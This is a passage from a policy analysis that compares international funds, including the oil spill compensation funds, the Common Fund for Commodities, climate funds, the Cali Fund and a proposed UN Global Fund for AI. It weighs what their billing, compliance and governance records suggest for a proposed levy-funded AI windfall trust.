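That 99.58% covers only what the fund has billed, and it can't bill for oil it doesn't know about. At the end of 2025, 29 member states and the Caribbean territory of Sint Maarten had reports missing. The Dominican Republic's missing reports go back to 1999. A windfall trust would have the same problem if a member under-reported its companies' sales.

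The 1992 Fund delays compensation to a state's public authorities after an oil spill if the state is at least two years behind with its reports, or has a company that far behind with its payments. Private victims, such as fishermen, can still collect, so the penalty falls on the government that was responsible for reporting. Sixteen states were in this position at the end of 2025, including Russia, which has two open spill cases from 2024.

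Since 2023 the fund's director has also been able to invoice companies based on estimates. These estimates appear to have added about 20 million tonnes, or 1.4%, to the 2024 total, which suggests that the missing reports cost the fund fairly little. But the threat of delayed compensation puts little pressure on a government that doesn't expect a spill.

The oil companies have no vote in the 1992 Fund. According to the IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026), an assembly of all the member states controls the budget and elects a committee of 15 states, whose main job is to approve settlements. Most governments don't seem to consider these powers worth contesting, since too few attended to form a quorum in April 2025.

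When the Supplementary Fund first charged its members in 2006, Japan accounted for 31.64% of the oil. A temporary rule capped any country's share of the bill at 20%, so Japanese companies paid about half as much per tonne as everyone else. The cap ended in 2010, once the members' combined tonnage had grown large enough. A cap like this needs many other payers to share the cost. In the four-state trust, it would cut A's bill from $12bn to $4bn, but B and C would have to pay twice as much to make up the difference.

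The oil spill funds are good evidence that an international body can bill companies directly, but much weaker evidence that companies or governments would accept a large levy. With oil at $80 a barrel, 2.4p a tonne is about 0.005% of its value, so a 2% levy would be several hundred times as large. Members also benefit from the oil spill funds, since each has its own coast to protect. And the fund stops charging when it has enough money, whereas a windfall trust would have no natural stopping point. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, the fund levied £118m and later returned £51.2m.

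The 1992 Fund manages well without the United States or mainland China as members because it can spread the cost over many importers. India, the largest of them, received 17% of the oil in 2024. The trust would depend far more on A, which would supply 60% of its money.

### A $6 billion plan to steady prices

In the 1970s developing countries wanted a far more ambitious fund to steady the prices of the raw materials they exported. It would have financed *buffer stocks*, reserves that a manager builds by buying when prices are low and sells from when they are high. In principle this protects producers from a slump and buyers from a shortage.

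The Common Fund for Commodities gives the original target as $6bn in its official history, which is more than $30bn in today's money. Governments were to contribute $2bn, and the fund would borrow the other $4bn. World Bank staff thought this would be too little, and estimated that a programme for 18 commodities would need a credit line of $11bn to $13bn.

Rich importing countries had the opposite worry. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1977), the British minister Edmund Dell supported the principle of a fund but called it premature to commit "a large and arbitrary sum" to buffer stocks. Producers and consumers hadn't yet worked out how many stocks were feasible or what they would cost. The objection was reasonable, because a buffer stock can run out of money if it keeps buying while the price falls, as the tin buffer stock did in 1985.

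Governments adopted the treaty creating the Common Fund for Commodities in June 1980, but it took effect only in June 1989, and the United States never ratified it. By 1989 several commodity agreements had collapsed and many governments preferred to leave prices to the market. The fund had a First Account for buffer stocks, which it never used to stabilize a price, and a Second Account for other work, such as research and development projects.

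The Common Fund for Commodities became a small development lender. It approved its first project in 1991 and initially gave mostly grants. Since reforms in 2014, it has mainly invested in businesses that work with small farmers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 21 newly approved projects, to which the fund committed $21m of its own money.

At the end of 2025 the two accounts held about $220m. Governments put up the First Account's money to steady commodity prices, but nearly two-thirds of it was in bonds, earning interest. Most of the rest was promissory notes, which are members' written promises to pay when asked.

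The fund's members must subscribe to shares, and have paid in about $129m this way, including $41m in promissory notes. Voluntary contributions have raised more, about $175m, but the original target was $280m. Almost all the money raised voluntarily came before 2025. The only general contribution in 2025 was $15,000 from the Philippines, although Britain and Germany also supported particular programmes.

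Votes depend partly on shares, so voluntary donors have gained little control. Norway has given 13% of the voluntary money but has 1% of the votes. Japan has given the most, $32m, but isn't a member. African, Asian and Latin American members together hold about two-thirds of the votes. This distribution of votes may have put some donors off, though they could equally have lost interest because the fund no longer had its original purpose.

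Russia still owes $6.9m for its shares, more than half of all unpaid capital, yet the annual report lists it with 4,257 votes, second only to Germany. Weighting votes by compliance would have reduced Russia's total.

The fund's slowness should worry the founders of a windfall trust more than its size. Thirteen years passed between the UN conference that called for negotiations in 1976 and the treaty's entry into force. Changes to the treaty that members approved in 2014 took effect only in January 2026. AI companies could earn and spend several large windfalls during delays that long.

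### An automatic share of carbon credits

The Adaptation Fund helps developing countries prepare for climate change, for example by building sea defences or planting drought-resistant crops. Its founders tried to free it from annual appeals to donors. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits they could sell to companies and governments in richer countries. The fund automatically received 2% of the credits from most projects, and the World Bank sold them on its behalf.

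The fund received 2% of the credits that projects earned, so its income rose and fell with the credit price. If projects earned 100 million credits in a year, the fund received two million. These would have been worth €24m at €12 each, roughly the price in 2010, but only €0.8m at 40 cents each, roughly the price in 2013.

Governments contributed heavily to the collapse. The European Union, the main buyer, restricted the credits its companies could use, just as a weak economy was reducing emissions and new projects were flooding the market. By the end of 2012 the fund had raised a little under $190m from credits, and has raised very little from them since.

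Climate Funds Update's *Climate Finance Fundamentals 3* (2026) puts the fund's total deposits at $2.1bn, so credit income can account for only about a tenth of the total. Most of the rest came from donor governments. Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling* describes the credit income as an innovation meant to reduce dependence on donors, and it did so for a few years. At the November 2025 climate summit, governments pledged about $135m to the fund, less than half its $300m annual target.

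The carbon market under the 2015 Paris Agreement is supposed to give the Adaptation Fund 5% of its credits, which would be a new source of income. In 2018 governments decided that the fund would stop serving the Kyoto Protocol once this money "becomes available". SLYCAN Trust's *Matters Related to the Adaptation Fund* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how to tell when this condition is met. The founders of a windfall trust should define such terms before any money depends on them.

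Income from a levy on AI revenue would probably be steadier than the income from carbon credits was, because people buy AI to use it, whereas demand for the credits came mainly from government rules. The levy income would still fall in a slump, so the trust would need its reserve.

Developing countries hold most of the seats on the Adaptation Fund's board. The fund also pioneered *direct access*, which lets a country's own institutions receive money without going through the World Bank or a UN agency. It has approved $1.45bn for 361 projects, or about $4m each.

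### Pledges to the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund, the largest of these funds, pays for projects that cut emissions in developing countries or help those countries adapt to climate change. It has no compulsory income, so every few years it asks governments, mostly rich ones, to pledge money.

According to Climate Funds Update, governments had pledged $30bn by the end of 2025 and paid in $23.8bn, or 79%. Some of the rest wasn't due yet, because the current round of pledges runs until 2027. Smaller funds had received a larger share of their pledges, with 96% for the Adaptation Fund and 95% for the Least Developed Countries Fund. Most governments keep these promises, so the bigger weakness of pledging is that each donor chooses how much to promise.

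A donor government can cancel its pledges to a climate fund. The United States pledged $3bn to the Green Climate Fund in 2014 and another $3bn in 2023, but had paid only $2bn when the Trump administration cancelled the remaining $4bn in 2025. No treaty obliged the United States to pay, so the fund had no debt to pursue. A country that stopped paying a windfall trust's levy would still owe the money.

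The fund has also been slow to spend. By late 2025 its board had approved roughly $19bn for projects, but the fund had paid out well under half of that. Some delay is normal, since a dam or a solar plant takes years to build and the fund pays in stages. Governments also have to apply through organisations the fund has approved, which can take years. The trust could pay D its national allocation in a single transfer, though it would have less control over how D spent the money.

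The board has 24 members, half from developed countries and half from developing ones. If they can't agree, a decision needs the support of four-fifths of the members present, and it fails if four members from either half vote against it. Donors and recipients can therefore block each other, much as they can under the Global Environment Facility's double majority. Donors also have influence because they can pledge less next time.

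### The loss and damage fund

The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage helps countries recover from harm that climate change has already caused. Developing countries had asked for something like it for decades, and governments agreed to create it in 2022. Contributions are voluntary, and by the autumn of 2025 governments had pledged just under $800m and paid in roughly half.

The fund set aside $250m for its first phase. The Third World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, reported that the board's ninth meeting, in mid-2026, was the first to consider funding requests from countries. The four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, totalled $77.4m, nearly a third of the $250m.

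By the end of June 2026 the fund had 176 requests in its pipeline. Even if each were for $5m, the smallest amount the fund allows, they would total $880m, more than governments had pledged by the previous autumn. Many requests will probably fail or shrink, but the fund can't meet the demand.

Fourteen of the board's 26 members come from developing countries. That gives them a majority, but not the four-fifths they need to win a vote when the board can't reach consensus. They also can't vote themselves more money, because the donors decide how much to give.

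### A voluntary charge on genetic data

The Cali Fund comes closest to the trust's idea of charging companies for gains that others helped create. Scientists publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases. A drug company can use a sequence from a rainforest plant without visiting the country where the plant grows or paying anyone there. AI companies face the same complaint when they train models on public data without paying the people who produced it.

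Members of the UN biodiversity convention launched the Cali Fund in February 2025. It asks companies in industries that rely on genetic sequence data, including drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, to contribute 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. The request applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20m in assets, $50m in sales and $5m in profit.

A company with a 10% profit margin would owe the same amount under either rate. A company with $10bn in revenue and $2bn in profit would owe $20m under the profit rate or $10m under the revenue rate, and would presumably choose the lower amount. Very profitable companies, which are the most likely to have earned a windfall, can therefore pay a smaller share of their profit than ordinary ones.

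Estimates before the launch suggested that the fund might raise up to $1bn a year, which would require contributions of 0.1% on $1 trillion of revenue. The first payment was $1,000, from TierraViva AI, a small British company.

This is an early result, and large companies may take time to decide. Some have worried about paying twice, since a few countries, including Brazil, have their own charges. But contributing also gives a company's rivals a small advantage, and there is no obvious penalty for not contributing. Governments could make the payment compulsory in their national laws, as the windfall trust's treaty would require its members to do.

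At least half of the Cali Fund's money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. This is an unusually direct promise to people instead of governments, but the fund has had little to distribute so far.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

In July 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on paying for AI capacity in poorer countries. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises it. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop advanced models. A Global Fund for AI would start with a target of $1bn to $3bn and help countries in the lowest tier reach the next one within two to four years. It would help them with computing power, data, skills, models and a national strategy.

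Governments and philanthropists would supply most of the money. The report also suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of relevant transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1bn would take $2 trillion of transactions. OpenAI would give at most $20m a year if the higher rate applied to all of its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with $800m under a 2% levy.

Spread over two to four years, the target comes to between $250m and $1.5bn a year. Curl estimated that an international body for sharing AI's benefits would cost $1bn to $10bn a year, so the fund would start at or below the bottom end of that range. It could still pay for useful work such as training officials, which costs much less than building data centres.

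A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and other groups would guide spending. Independent technical panels would assess proposals. The report also favours paying grants only as countries meet agreed goals. D might get computing time and training this way, but it couldn't spend the money on clinics.

Guterres repeated the call at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with a target of $3bn. The plan still relies on voluntary contributions, and the Cali Fund's start is a bad sign for those expected from companies.

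### Compulsion and control

The oil spill funds and the Cali Fund both seek small sums from many companies in many countries. The 1992 Fund compels companies to pay and has collected almost everything it billed, while the Cali Fund, which is voluntary, began with $1,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Cali Fund is much newer and asks for a larger share of revenue. Oil is also easy to measure at ports, while few outsiders can tell which genetic sequences a company has used. Even so, the difference is so large that compulsion probably explains much of it.

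The Green Climate Fund has raised far more from governments' voluntary pledges than the oil spill funds have from compulsory charges. This may be because governments accept compulsory charges mainly when the sums are small and insist on pledges when they are large, so the difference doesn't show that compulsion reduces income. If so, governments would be least willing to accept a charge like the windfall trust's, which would be both large and compulsory. The four-state trust would charge its members $20bn a year, about 84% of what the Green Climate Fund has received since it was founded.

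The Green Climate Fund, where donors hold half the board seats, has received about 11 times as much from them as the Adaptation Fund has received from all sources. The loss and damage fund and the Common Fund for Commodities both give developing countries a majority, and both are short of money. This fits the view that rich countries pay more when they have more control. But governments intended the Green Climate Fund to be the main channel for climate money, and it pays for cutting emissions as well as adapting to climate change, so they might have given it more regardless of how its board seats were divided.

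Donors can also influence a fund without voting. Curl notes that some observers thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. Curl proposes that an AI body should be able to do its essential work even if all voluntary contributions stopped. For extra gifts tied to particular projects, Curl cites proposals by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to require several donors and limit the share any one provides. A trust could adopt both rules, but neither would help much with a compulsory levy when one member owes 60% of it.

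These funds pay for spill damage, loans to businesses, climate projects or training, and voters in a paying country can see what the money is for. None of the funds divides its income among countries to spend as they wish, so it is hard to judge from their records how those voters would react to an unrestricted payment to D's treasury.

| Fund | Who pays | Compulsory? | Money so far | Who decides | Who receives |
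|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | Yes | £823m paid in compensation since 1978 | All member states | People, businesses and governments harmed by spills |
| Common Fund for Commodities | Mostly governments | Shares are, other contributions aren't | About $129m for shares, including promissory notes, and $175m in voluntary contributions | Members, with votes partly based on shares | Businesses and projects that support commodity producers |
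| Adaptation Fund | Carbon credit projects at first, now mostly donor governments | The share of credits is, donations aren't | $2.1bn received | A board with a developing-country majority | Adaptation projects in developing countries |
| Green Climate Fund | Mostly rich governments | No | $23.8bn received of $30bn pledged | A board split equally between developed and developing countries | Climate projects in developing countries |
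| Loss and damage fund | Mostly rich governments | No | Roughly half of nearly $800m pledged by autumn 2025 | A board with 14 of 26 seats for developing countries | Developing countries harmed by climate change |
| Cali Fund | Companies that use genetic data | No | First payment of $1,000 | Members of the biodiversity convention | Conservation, with at least half for Indigenous peoples and local communities |
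| Global Fund for AI (proposed) | Governments, philanthropists and perhaps technology companies | No | Initial target of $1bn to $3bn | A committee of donors, UN bodies and others | Countries with little AI capacity |
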